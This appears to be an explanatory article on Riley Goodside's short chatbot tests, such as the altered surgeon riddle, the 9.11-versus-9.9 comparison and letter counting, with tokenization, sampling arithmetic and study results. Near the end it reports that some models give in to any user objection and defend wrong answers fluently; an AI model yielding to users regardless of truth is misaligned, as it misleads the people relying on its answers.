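# Riley Goodside's Modified Riddles and Other Tests of Chatbot Reasoning

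## Who Riley Goodside is and how his tests work

Riley Goodside is a prompt engineer, someone who writes and tests the text that people give to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He previously worked in data science at OkCupid, Grindr and CopyAI, according to TWIML's podcast profile *Riley Goodside*. By August 2023 he was staff prompt engineer at Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, according to the company's *The Past and Future of Prompt Engineering*. He had built an audience before taking that job, having spent most of 2022 posting his experiments with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*, a podcast episode from July 2024, lists his account among the "must-follow accounts in AI". Goodside told its host, Nathan Labenz, that the posting was to some extent "a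 campaign to break into the AI industry".

Some of Goodside's early findings were about what models could do well. He told the news site Semafor that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on short instructions, and that he discovered by playing with it that it could follow a whole page of them. At Scale AI, much of his work became red teaming, which means looking for a model's failures before someone else finds them. He also posted less. One reason, he told The Cognitive Revolution, was that serious prompts had come to look like computer code, and nobody wants to review code on a social network. A one-line question that a strong model gets wrong is still easy to follow there.

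### The form of the tests

Goodside asks a leading model one short question that most people can answer, then posts a screenshot of the question and the reply. His best-known test is a modified riddle, which is a well-known riddle that someone has changed so that its usual answer is wrong, often because the change removes the puzzle altogether. In his version of an old riddle about a surgeon, the question states the answer. In another test, he asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger.

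Interconnects' *Interviewing Riley Goodside on the science of prompting*, a podcast episode from September 2024, describes him as a regular poster of "incisive prompts" that bring out notable behaviour in the most popular models. His tests are easy to check, largely because they are short. A reader needs no training to see that the reply is wrong, and anyone with an account can paste the same line into the same chatbot to see its response. Most published tests of language models have hundreds or thousands of questions, many of them beyond the average reader, and give the result as a percentage.

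Goodside told Semafor that the models of the time were weak at exact calculation with large numbers, writing a word backwards, and keeping track of positions in a list, which gave him material for tests. To illustrate the last weakness, he described a stack of coloured plates, gave two instructions for inserting new plates above or below particular colours, and asked for the final order. He said models were "terrible" at this. A model asked for ten examples of something might also give nine or eleven.

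### How a model produces its answer

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

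P(reply) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × P(token 3 | question, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Once a token is in the text, all later tokens depend on it. A model that opens with a wrong answer will often write a fluent justification for it, because justifications tend to follow answers in ordinary writing.

Tokens also explain some of the odder failures. Goodside told Semafor that the model receives text in chunks averaging about four characters, so to reverse a word it must rearrange letters it never receives separately. *5 items tagged “rileygoodside”*, on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, describes a stranger case. The string " davidjl", with a leading space, had its own token in GPT-4's vocabulary, possibly because a Reddit user with a similar name had posted more than 160,000 times in a forum devoted to counting. When asked to repeat the string, GPT-4 returned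 "jndl" or "JDL" instead. Goodside calls such cases "glitch tokens".

The software usually picks tokens partly by chance. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3. If the software draws at random with those probabilities, the reply is wrong in 30% of runs. A setting called temperature can widen or narrow the gap between the probabilities without changing the model. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, they become 0.49 and 0.09, or about 84% and 16% after rescaling. As T approaches zero, the software almost always picks the likelier token, so the wrong answer rarely appears.

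A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or o3, is a language model that its developer has trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, typically by rewarding attempts that end in a correct result. The model still produces one token at a time, but its answer now follows those steps instead of coming directly after the question. A couple of months before o1 came out, Goodside told The Cognitive Revolution why that should help. Ordinary text leaves out the work behind it. A writer who gives the product of 57 and 125 has probably stopped to use a calculator, but only the result appears in the text. A model that learns from such text learns to produce the result in one go, which is hard. If the model first writes down that 57 × 100 is 5,700 and that 57 × 25 is 1,425, it can easily add them to get 7,125.

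Famous riddles, by contrast, appear many times in the text that models learn from, with question and answer together. The surgeon riddle turns up on joke pages and in teaching materials. *When a stereotype dumbfounds* (Morehouse, Kurdi and colleagues, 2022), a psychology paper on the belief that surgeons are men, quotes it at the start of its abstract. *The Human Experience* (Peterson, 2020), an open textbook, includes an answer page for it. Each copy makes a model more likely to give the usual answer after the usual words. At the extreme, the model memorises the riddle and can reproduce it and its solution nearly verbatim. A modified riddle keeps most of the familiar words but changes a few so that it needs a new answer, while the model's training still favours the old one.

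That also means a test can become less useful over time. Goodside told The Cognitive Revolution that the web data used to train GPT-3 contained almost no chatbot conversations, whereas newer models learn from a web full of them, especially those people thought worth sharing. Widely shared screenshots of failures, and the replies explaining the mistakes, are training material too. If a later model answers the same question correctly, it may be better at reading questions, or it may have been trained on that one.

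### What one screenshot can establish

A single genuine screenshot shows that a model can make a particular error. That is enough to refute a claim that the model never fails at questions of that kind, and the failure is more embarrassing the easier the question is. But one screenshot doesn't show how often the model makes the error, and it leaves out most of the conditions someone else would need to know to interpret the result.

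The model version is one such condition. Companies update their chatbots without changing the product name, so a failure in March may be gone by June. Earlier messages in the same chat, or a user's saved preferences, can also affect the reply without appearing in the picture. A shared conversation with the chatbot of Mistral AI, a French developer, shows a wrong reply to the modified surgeon riddle. It is dated May 29, with no year or model version. By contrast, a log that Willison posted on the code-sharing site GitHub under the account name simonw (2025) records the model's identifier, the full question and the time to the second. A second log from simonw (2025), made less than four minutes later, has the same question and model but adds a system prompt.

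A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the user's message in its chatbot, usually hidden from the user. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) discussed the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The Claude 3.7 prompt, from February 2025, included instructions to number each letter when asked to count letters, and to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word before answering, in case the puzzle was "a new variant". Both instructions look like fixes for the kinds of failures that Goodside's tests expose, and Willison interpreted them that way. Anthropic's system prompts apply in its web and mobile apps but not in its API, the interface through which programmers reach the model directly. Two people could therefore test Claude 3.7 on the same modified riddle, one in the app with a warning about such riddles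 and the other through the API without it.

Anthropic dropped both instructions for Claude 4 in May 2025, and Willison tested Claude Sonnet 4 in the app and through the API. In both, it counted letters correctly but got Goodside's riddle wrong. Restoring the old puzzle instruction did not correct its answer, so the system prompt evidently does not fully explain these results. But these were only a handful of runs, and they have the same weakness as a screenshot.

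How much that weakness matters is a matter of arithmetic. Take a model that errs on some question in 30% of runs, and suppose that each run is a new chat, so that the runs are independent. The chance of five correct replies in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7^5, about 0.17. The chance of at least one error in five tries is what remains, 1 − 0.7^5, about 83%. Somebody who tries five times will probably have a failure to post, although the model answers correctly more than twice as often as not. The same formula with other numbers gives the chance of at least one error:

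| Error rate per run | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |

The tries can come from different people. If a hundred people each ask once, a model that is right 99 times in 100 will more likely than not give at least one of them a wrong answer to screenshot.

A single success is no better as evidence than a single failure. If a model fails a riddle 30% of the time, a sceptic who repeats the test will probably get a correct reply, but that doesn't refute the reported failure. Even ten correct replies out of ten don't rule out a substantial error rate, since a model that fails 26% of the time would get all ten right about one time in twenty.

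People are more likely to post a chatbot's failures on easy questions than its correct answers, which aren't news, and the failures are more likely to spread once posted. Selecting among wordings adds to this bias. Goodside described prompt engineering to Semafor as trying many prompts and taking "whichever one works best", and a person who looks for failures that way will post only the wording that made the model fail. The posted failures are still real, but their number is very weak evidence of how often a model fails unless somebody has counted all the attempts.

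Controlled studies do measure how often models fail. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which tests both language models and people on riddles, reports the accuracy of five models under two conditions, with a 95% confidence interval for each figure. In the condition that was harder for the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91.1% of the time (interval 84.8 to 94.9) and Claude Opus 4.6 only 30.1% of the time (19.5 to 43.3). In the easier condition, they scored 97.8% and 98.8%. These figures are averages over many riddles, so they do not show how often a model would miss a particular one. Both models gave some wrong answers in the harder condition, so a screenshot of one from each would make them look equally bad despite the large difference in accuracy.

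## The surgeon riddle with the answer written into it

The riddle that Goodside altered is an old one about a stereotype. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a philosophy paper about whether language models have minds, quotes a typical version. A father and son are in a car crash, and the father dies. The son reaches the hospital alive, but the surgeon refuses to treat him: "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The listener is meant to work out that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

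The story contains no contradiction, because the surgeon could be the boy's mother or a second father, such as a stepfather, an adoptive father or the other man in a couple. It seems impossible because people tend to assume that the surgeon is a man and that a boy has only one father, which would make the surgeon the man who died. Grzankowski and colleagues remark that people today might just as readily think of another father, and Peterson accepts that answer as well as the mother. Peterson cites a Boston University study in which only 15% of the people tested thought of the mother.

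### What Goodside changed

Goodside's version leaves out the crash and the death. The speaker is "the emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father", in the wording Willison gives, and he exclaims, "I can't operate on this boy! He's my son!" The usual question follows: "How is this possible?"

Each part of this either removes the puzzle or restates its solution:

- "Emphatically male" rules out the mother, which is the answer everyone knows.
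- "Who is also the boy's father" gives away the relationship that a solver of the original has to work out.
- "I can't operate on this boy!" is an ordinary refusal, since surgeons generally avoid operating on their own children.
- "He's my son!" follows directly from his being the boy's father.
- "How is this possible?" asks for a way out of a conflict, but there is no dead father for the surgeon's words to conflict with.

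A correct reply is that the surgeon is the boy's father, as the question states, and that there is nothing to explain. The last line hints at a catch, and a person might also look for one, but they would find the answer a few words earlier.

### Where the altered riddle came from

Goodside doesn't seem to have been the first to alter this riddle. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes a newsletter about AI, used a version of it in *On Jagged AGI* (2025). He credits Colin Fraser, a data scientist, with first exploring the concept and Goodside with expanding it. Mollick gives no dates and doesn't quote Fraser's wording, so it is unclear how much of the "emphatically male" version was new when Goodside posted it.

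The earliest dated record of Goodside's version is a May 2024 post, which Grzankowski and colleagues cite to support the claim that models keep answering "the mother" even when the question emphasises that the surgeon is male. They don't name the model in the post or quote its reply, so the citation is good evidence of when Goodside was posting the riddle but doesn't establish which model got the riddle wrong.

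Grzankowski and colleagues describe another alteration, in which the boy's mother dies in the crash. They report that models still answer that the surgeon is the boy's mother, which would make the surgeon the dead woman unless the boy had two mothers. They do not attribute this version to Goodside. The surgeon question is the only altered riddle that they, Mollick or Willison credit to him.

In Mollick's own version, a boy who has been in a car accident arrives at the emergency room, and the surgeon says, "I can operate on this boy!" Mollick has removed the father, the death and the line about the surgeon's son, and has changed "can't" to "can", so there is no longer a puzzle to solve.

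### What the models answered

These versions differ enough that results on one don't carry over to another, though people often treat them as one test. The dated or partly dated replies follow.

| Date | Model | Wording | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Not named | Surgeon emphasised as male | The mother | Grzankowski and colleagues, citing Goodside |
| April 2025 | o3 | "I can operate on this boy!" | The mother | *On Jagged AGI* |
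| 25 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, in the app | "Emphatically male surgeon" | Two fathers | Willison |
| 25 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, through the API | "Emphatically male surgeon" | Two fathers | simonw |
| 25 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, through the API with the old puzzle instruction | "Emphatically male surgeon" | Two fathers | simonw |
| 29 May, no year | Mistral's chatbot, version unknown | "Emphatically male surgeon" | The mother | The shared conversation |

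The clearest failure in the table came from Mistral's chatbot. Although the question emphatically described the surgeon as male, the chatbot replied that the surgeon was the boy's mother. It then explained that the riddle challenges the assumption that a surgeon must be male. Both the answer and the explanation fit the original riddle but contradict the question.

OpenAI's o3 is the only model in the table that its developer presents primarily as a reasoning model, and it still answered that the surgeon is the mother. Mollick writes that it "insists" on this answer, and a reader's comment under his post quotes the line "Yep it really is that simple" from one of his screenshots. Willison (2025) quoted the post on 20 April, so the test is no later than that. Mollick attributes the error to the classic riddle appearing so often in o3's training data that the model failed to generalise to the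 new problem, "at least initially". He also names o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 among the new models, but reports no answer from either to this riddle.

His wording is a weaker test than Goodside's, though, because "can" could easily be a typing error for "can't". Another reader suggested that o3 had passed over the gaps in the riddle just as it passes over typing errors. That is a reasonable guess, and some people would make the same correction, but it doesn't fully excuse the answer. Even with "can't", the question doesn't mention a dead father or say that the boy is the surgeon's son, so o3 would still have had to supply most of the old riddle itself. This defence is harder to make for Goodside's wording, because "emphatically male" can't be mistaken for a typing error.

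In *Ask ChatGPT how many r's are in the word strawberry*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, a user gave ChatGPT the version in which a mother and son are in an accident that kills the mother. ChatGPT correctly answered that the surgeon was the boy's father, but added that people often assume the surgeon must be male. That is the lesson of the original riddle, and it makes no sense here because the surgeon is male. The correct answer seems to conflict with the claim by Grzankowski and colleagues that models persist in answering "the mother" to this version, but different models, or different runs of the same one, can give different answers. The post gives neither a model version nor a date.

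No reliable results on the surgeon riddle turned up for GPT-4o, o1, or any model released in late 2025 or 2026. *The Riddle Riddle*, from June 2026, is the closest recent evidence. It tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 altered riddles, but the surgeon riddle was not among them, and the models answered with extended reasoning switched off. It is therefore unclear how well current reasoning models answer Goodside's question, and they may have trained on it by now.

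The table can't show a trend either. Each row covers only one run or very few, and the two models with the best-documented replies, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered different questions.

### Why "two fathers" is a different error

Claude Sonnet 4 told Willison that the boy had two fathers, a more interesting mistake than saying that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

The answer "the mother" contradicts Goodside's question. A model that gives it has either failed to use the words "male" and "father" or given them far less weight than the familiar words around them. "Two fathers" is consistent with the question, since the boy may have another father besides the surgeon, but nothing in the question suggests or requires one. A second father solves the original riddle, where one father is dead and the surgeon must be somebody else.

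In the simonw log of the run without a system prompt, Sonnet 4 wrote that the surgeon could be an adoptive father, a stepfather or one of a same-sex couple, while "the man who died in the crash" was the other father. Willison had not mentioned a crash or a death. The model had added the dead father from the original riddle and then explained how the boy could have two fathers.

Further down in the same reply, the model wrote that Willison's version "specifies the surgeon is male" and gave this as the reason for choosing two fathers over the usual answer. So it used the new information to choose among the old riddle's known solutions, but not to check whether there was still a riddle. It also adjusted the moral, closing with the claim that the puzzle shows how assumptions about "typical" families can limit people's thinking.

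In Willison's summary, the model's answer is that the boy "must" have two fathers. The answer in the API log is slightly less firm. It gives two fathers as the "most likely explanation" and adds that the surgeon might be a grandfather or an uncle who thinks of the boy as a son. Those alternatives are worse than the main answer because the question states that the surgeon is "the boy's father".

A marker who checked only whether the reply called the surgeon the boy's father would count "two fathers" as correct, but one who asked whether the model had seen that there was no puzzle would count it as wrong, as Willison did. The stricter marking is fairer here because that is what the riddle tests. But it counts both "the mother" and "two fathers" as failures, so anyone using it needs to report the two answers separately, or a change from one to the other would not show.

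Willison then asked the model why the surgeon couldn't "just be the boy's dad". It agreed at once, and wrote that it had been trying to solve a puzzle "that wasn't really there". It also listed good reasons for a surgeon to refuse to operate on his own son, including hospital policy and the effect of emotion on his judgement. This shows that the model could explain the situation sensibly, but it is poor evidence that the model could have done so unaided, since Willison's question contained the answer and chatbots readily agree with people who correct them.

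### The puzzle instruction in Claude's system prompt

Anthropic evidently knew about this kind of failure before Willison's test, since it had instructed Claude 3.7 in its prompt to quote a classic puzzle's premises before answering.

This may work because copying out the premises repeats the altered words right before the answer. In Goodside's riddle, those words would be "emphatically male" and "the boy's father." If a model answers immediately, the text just before its answer is a question that closely resembles a famous one.

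When the instruction disappeared with Claude 4, Willison wondered whether the new models could manage without such a "hack". Sonnet 4's first answers suggested they couldn't, so he supplied the instruction as his own system prompt.

In the simonw log of that run, the model followed the instruction exactly. It quoted the question in full, identified a classic riddle with "an important modification", gave the mother as the traditional solution, and pointed out that Willison's version explicitly made the surgeon male and the boy's father. It still offered three explanations: the boy had two fathers, the surgeon had adopted him, or the surgeon was his stepfather. It settled on a same-sex couple as the most straightforward. The model had again added someone who was not in the question, this time another father who had brought the boy to the hospital.

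Willison kept going, without giving the answer away as he had before:

1. He told the model that there was a fourth possibility. It proposed that the surgeon was the boy's grandfather.
2. He said no, and that it was missing the most obvious one. It proposed that there were two different boys.
3. He said no again, told it that it would kick itself, and asked it to think step by step. It then wrote that the surgeon was already the boy's father in the setup, so that the puzzle "disappears entirely".

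The whole exchange took little more than a minute. The right answer came straight after the request to think step by step, but by then Willison had also rejected two further guesses and hinted twice that the solution was obvious, and any of this could have helped. Separating the causes would take several fresh chats, some with only the request and some with only the hints.

Judging from the log, the instruction was fairly clearly aimed at a different mistake. Quoting the premises guards against missing a changed word, but Sonnet 4 had not missed it even without the instruction. It had trouble with the next step, which was to conclude from the changed words that no explanation was needed. The instruction was to check for a new variant, but it included no guidance on what to do if the model found one and no mention that a variant might have no puzzle in it. Adding a sentence about this might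 have worked better, but Willison did not report trying it.

His test also doesn't show whether the instruction ever worked on Claude 3.7, the model Anthropic wrote it for. He gave a newer model that one sentence from the Claude 3.7 prompt, without the rest, and reported no runs of Claude 3.7 on the riddle with or without it. Anthropic may have had good results with the sentence on the older model, or may have included it as a precaution that did little for this riddle.

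## Comparing 9.11 with 9.9 and counting letters

In July 2024, Goodside asked GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, "9.11 and 9.9 - which is bigger?", and it answered 9.11. This was his other famous test, and it was not based on an old riddle.

The right answer is 9.9. It helps to write it as 9.90, so that both numbers have the same number of digits:

9.11 = 9 + 1/10 + 1/100

9.90 = 9 + 9/10 + 0/100

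The number 9.9 is larger than 9.11 by 0.79. Their whole parts are equal, but 9.9 has the larger tenths digit, 9 rather than 1. Anyone who reads the digits after the point as whole numbers will compare 11 with 9 and wrongly conclude that 9.11 is larger.

### Where the question came from

The best evidence for Goodside's part is *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), a South China Morning Post report from 18 July carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star. It says the test went viral after posts on X by Goodside and by Bill Yuchen Lin, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, but doesn't say who posted first. Volkov, in *Large Language Models Fail Basic Math*, calls Goodside the discoverer. The wording of his question also comes from that article, but it doesn't date his post and makes some shaky technical claims. Goodside clearly helped to make the question famous, but it is less certain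 that he was the first to ask it.

When Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) mention the comparison of 9.11 and 9.9 in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, they cite Zikai Xie's *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024). Xie does not claim to have found the error, and describes it as already "discovered and widely discussed".

A similar question came up in China that month. On 13 July the television contest *Singer* ranked Sun Nan, with 13.8% of a vote, above Chanté Moore, with 13.11%, and some viewers complained that the ranking was wrong. In one online poll of 5,191 people, 8% said 13.11 was the larger number, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Talent Show Exposes Stupidity of AI — and Some Humans*. Other viewers asked chatbots which number was larger. It is unclear whether this argument and the posts on X were connected.

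Goodside wrote on X that he wanted to help people understand and fix such failures, not to undermine the models. He found this one shocking because models had become much better at arithmetic, so "any reduction in frequency is also a delayed increase in severity".

### What other models answered

The Star reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral AI model also chose 9.11, and Volkov reports that Google's Gemini Advanced did too. Claude correctly expanded both numbers into tenths and hundredths, then concluded that 9.11 was larger by 0.01.

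The Chinese news outlet Yicai asked 12 models the question, and eight answered 9.11. These results are not a very reliable ranking. Yicai counted ByteDance's Doubao among the failures, but The Star reports that Doubao answered correctly and gave an example with dollar prices. Baidu's Ernie Bot passed Yicai's test, but in Volkov's account it began correctly and then reached the wrong conclusion. Reporters seem to have asked each chatbot only once or a few times, and probably not in the same words.

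After repeated attempts, Goodside reportedly found that the models made the error when he named the two numbers before asking which was bigger, but answered correctly when he asked the question first. Changing the punctuation made no difference. Sixth Tone found ChatGPT's answers about 13.11 and 13.8 "seemingly random", though ChatGPT did better when the reporter wrote 13.8 as 13.80.

### Why the models chose 9.11

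One popular guess is that the models read 9.11 as something other than a decimal. Software version 9.11 is newer than version 9.9, section 9.11 of a book comes after section 9.9, and the date 9/11 comes after 9/9. All three uses are common in the text that models learn from.

Some evidence supports this. ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Kimi corrected themselves when users added "in terms of numerical value", according to TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024). But a second try can succeed just because the user has hinted that the first answer was wrong, and when Goodside specified real numbers, the reply was still wrong. Claude's use of tenths and hundredths is also hard to explain if it was reading the numbers as versions. None of these trials shows whether the chatbots read the numbers as dates, versions or book sections, so choosing among them is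 a guess.

The usual technical explanation is that the model is misled by how the numbers are split into tokens. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", so the model compares the last tokens and finds 11 greater than 9. The survey presents this as the cause without reporting a test of it. Volkov points out that OpenAI's software gives "9" the identifying number 24 and "11" the number 994, as though the larger identifier made the model favour 9.11. This is a misunderstanding, because the identifiers are just positions in a list and their size has no meaning.

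Tokenization may well make the mistake more likely, but it can't be the whole explanation, because swapping the order of the question and the options changed the answer without changing the digits of either number.

Sometimes a model's answer barely depends on the numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested models on comparing numbers written in different notations. The best of the small open models was right 70% of the time and the worst 50%, no better than guessing. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose whichever number came second. GPT-4.1 scored over 92% and made errors especially when the two numbers were close. Position might also play some part in Goodside's result, where the wrong answer came first. An easy way to check would be to swap 9.11 and 9.9 in his sentence and run it many times.

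Xie tested whether the order of answer and reasoning matters. He noticed that wrong replies always opened with the answer, so he asked Claude to give its answer first and then its reasoning. Claude got the comparison wrong, although it had been right when he asked the plain question. In a small trial on 30 other questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo contradicted itself on seven when he reversed the order. These results help to explain why a model keeps a wrong first answer, but not why that answer was 9.11.

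### How tokens hide letters

Letter counting is the other simple task that good models failed in 2024, usually when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". People often mention it alongside Goodside's tests, but there is no good reason to credit him with it. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"*, from August 2024, shows it spreading through other people's posts, including one by the novelist John Scalzi. Willison discusses both "strawberry" and the surgeon riddle in one post but names Goodside only in connection with the riddle. Goodside's own examples of this kind are the reversed words and miscounted lists from the Semafor interview, which he described as general weaknesses without providing a record of particular runs.

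The difficulty with counting letters starts when text is split into tokens, before the model processes it. Most current systems build their list of tokens with byte-pair encoding. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that this method finds chunks of text that occur often and gives each one its own entry. Different companies have different lists, so their systems may split the same word differently.

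GPT-4o's software splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024). The model therefore receives three identifying numbers instead of the ten letters a person sees. To count the r's, it must have learned from its training text that "st" has none, "raw" has one and "berry" has two, and then add 0 + 1 + 2.

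### What Fu and colleagues measured

Fu and colleagues tested eight models from Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI on 10,000 randomly chosen English words. They asked the models to count every letter in each word without writing out any steps, and marked a word wrong if any count was off. GPT-4o did best, getting 17% of the words wrong. Most of the models got more than half wrong. This is a harsher test than asking about one letter, and the percentages are mainly of historical interest because the models are now old.

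The pattern of errors has held up better over time. Fu and colleagues calculated how closely errors correlated with various features of a word, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. They counted "repeated letters" as the number of letters minus the number of different letters, so "strawberry" has 10 − 8 = 2.

| Feature of the word | Correlation with errors, lowest to highest of the eight models |
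|---|---|
| How common the word is | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Repeated letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

Rare words were no harder than common ones. Models were mostly right about letters that appeared once, and they seldom reported letters that weren't in the word. They went wrong when a letter appeared two or three times, usually by giving too low a number. Fu and colleagues also compared letters that appeared twice inside one token with letters that appeared once in each of two tokens. They found similar error rates and concluded that tokens were not the main problem.

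That comparison shows only that spreading the letters over two tokens makes little difference, because the letters are hidden inside tokens in both cases. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, ran a better test that removed the tokens' effect altogether. They gave models the characters separately and saw no noticeable improvement. Together, the two studies make a good case that counting is difficult for these models even when they can identify the letters.

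The instructions in the study by Fu and colleagues used "strawberry" as a worked example, and the example as printed leaves out the letter t. If the models received it that way, they were following a faulty example. The omission probably didn't matter much, since most of the errors involved repeated letters rather than missing ones.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small open models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families still scored close to the 33% on letter counting that random guessing would produce. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word. Fu and colleagues had suggested that a similar tendency might cause errors, because most letters appear in a word once or not at all, so a model that defaults to the usual count will undercount repeated letters.

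### How later models did

OpenAI's o1-preview correctly compared 9.11 with 9.9 in September 2024, two months after Goodside's post. The journalist Timothy Lee reported this in Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* and found that the model solved every text puzzle from his earlier reviews. In May 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" for Willison without the old instruction to number each letter.

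By 2026 the decimal question was no longer much of a test. The AI company Opper asked it of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, and all four gave the answer 9.9. Three smaller or older models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gave the same answer in Opper's other poll. These appear to be single runs on a vendor's site, but they all agree. Claude Fable 5's answer also included a warning against "treating these like version numbers", which suggests that its training text included discussion of this mistake.

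Some models may now make the opposite mistake. 16x Eval, a company that sells software for testing models, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro which software version was bigger, 9.9 or 9.11. The model chose 9.9, although version 9.11 comes after version 9.9.

Letter counting looked less settled, at least in late 2025. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots from 16 November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini fail on slight variants of the "strawberry" question. Gemini answered wrongly when the word had an extra r and the question included a distracting remark in brackets. These failures were selected from "a few attempts", and the paper gives no count of the successes. The best models answered the plain question correctly, and the paper presents separate screenshots from 7 January 2026 as evidence that developers had explicitly trained recent models on it.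 No tallies of right and wrong answers to letter questions were found for the strongest models of 2026.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A model can compare 9.11 with 9.9 more easily if it first writes 9.9 as 9.90. Its reply then contains two numbers of the same length, and it only has to compare the tenths digits, 1 and 9. As in Goodside's example of 57 × 125, each step is easy on its own. Understanding AI adds that a small step such as "2+5=7" is far more likely than a long sum to have appeared in the training text.

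To count letters, the model can spell out the word and keep a running total: s, t, r (1), a, w, b, e, r (2), r (3), y. Spelling puts the individual letters in the text, and the model can work out each new total from the previous one and the current letter. This may also explain why Xu and Ma saw so little benefit from separate characters. The letters were visible, but the model still had to produce the total in one step.

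Writing out the steps helps only if the steps are right. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), the small model Qwen2.5-7B reasons at length about 9.11 and 9.8. It identifies the decimal parts as .11 and .8, but then makes the mistake within its working, concluding that .11 is greater "since 11 is greater than 8".

Errors are also more likely in long tasks. Understanding AI calculates that a model with a 2% chance of error at each step has only a 36% chance (0.98^50) of completing 50 steps without an error. Malek and colleagues asked models to count one character in a whole paragraph and gave each model five attempts at every problem. On the shorter paragraphs, OpenAI's o1 solved all of the problems, GPT-4o solved 15%, and DeepSeek's R1 solved only 5%. R1 is also a reasoning model, so o1's written steps alone may not explain its lead over GPT-4o.

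A more reliable method is to have the model write a short program that does the counting. Xu and Ma found that models trained for coding could complete the study's counting tasks perfectly this way. In July 2024, Alibaba's Qwen was already using Python to compare 9.11 with 9.9.

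## What the errors show about pattern matching and reasoning

### What Goodside has said about them

Little turned up on how Goodside interprets the surgeon riddle. His fullest comments on such tests come from his interview with Interconnects, which covers letter counting and the 9.11 question but not the riddle. He called the popular examples "rookie mistakes", meaning tasks that people in the industry had long known models couldn't do. He said they keep coming back because the public finds it confusing that a model so good at other tasks fails at a trivial one. He granted that colleagues who lose patience with these questions "have a point", but he thought the failures had become more important to fix because many people now using the models had never heard of these failures.

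Goodside's comments do not amount to a claim that models cannot reason. In the same interview he said that o1 benefited from working on a problem for longer, whereas GPT-4o tended to go deeper into a failed line of reasoning. In a September 2024 post that Willison quotes, he described o1's thinking as "gloriously effective at times", though also "dreamlike". That December he wrote that a model hasn't really read the books in its training data, because "to read is to think" and a model can think only while producing text.

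In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published absurd questions that GPT-3 had answered as if they made sense, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. Goodside recalled that someone, he believed at OpenAI, had fixed almost all of the answers just by telling the model that it could call a silly question silly. The surgeon riddle also rests on a false assumption, that there is a conflict to explain.

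### Different causes, similar confidence

In the riddle errors, the model repeats a memorised answer. Letter-counting errors come partly from tokens, which hide the letters, and a model that miscounts the r's in an ordinary word has no famous text to repeat. The cause of the 9.11 error is still unclear. These failures therefore need different remedies. A short program can count letters, but it would not help with the surgeon riddle, where the model already has access to every relevant word.

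What they have in common is that the model may defend a wrong answer fluently. Malek and colleagues give a good example, based on a question that psychologists use to study judgement. The original describes Linda, a bright, outspoken woman with a history of activism, and asks which is more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, but it can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

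P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The altered question states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The second option is therefore certain. OpenAI's o1 chose the bank teller and cited the inequality. The inequality is true, so checking only the mathematics would not reveal the error. But the inequality has no bearing on the altered question, because neither option combines two claims.

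A model's willingness to back down isn't good evidence that its first answer was wrong, either. Goodside told Interconnects that OpenAI's models would always take the user's side when told they were wrong, while Claude would eventually insist that it was right. A model that gives in to every objection will do so even when its first answer was right.

### Riddles and their literal twins

If models answer mainly from resemblance, they should do badly when someone keeps most of a riddle's words but changes its answer. *The Riddle Riddle*, a Princeton study, took 30 riddles from the internet and altered each one to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday.

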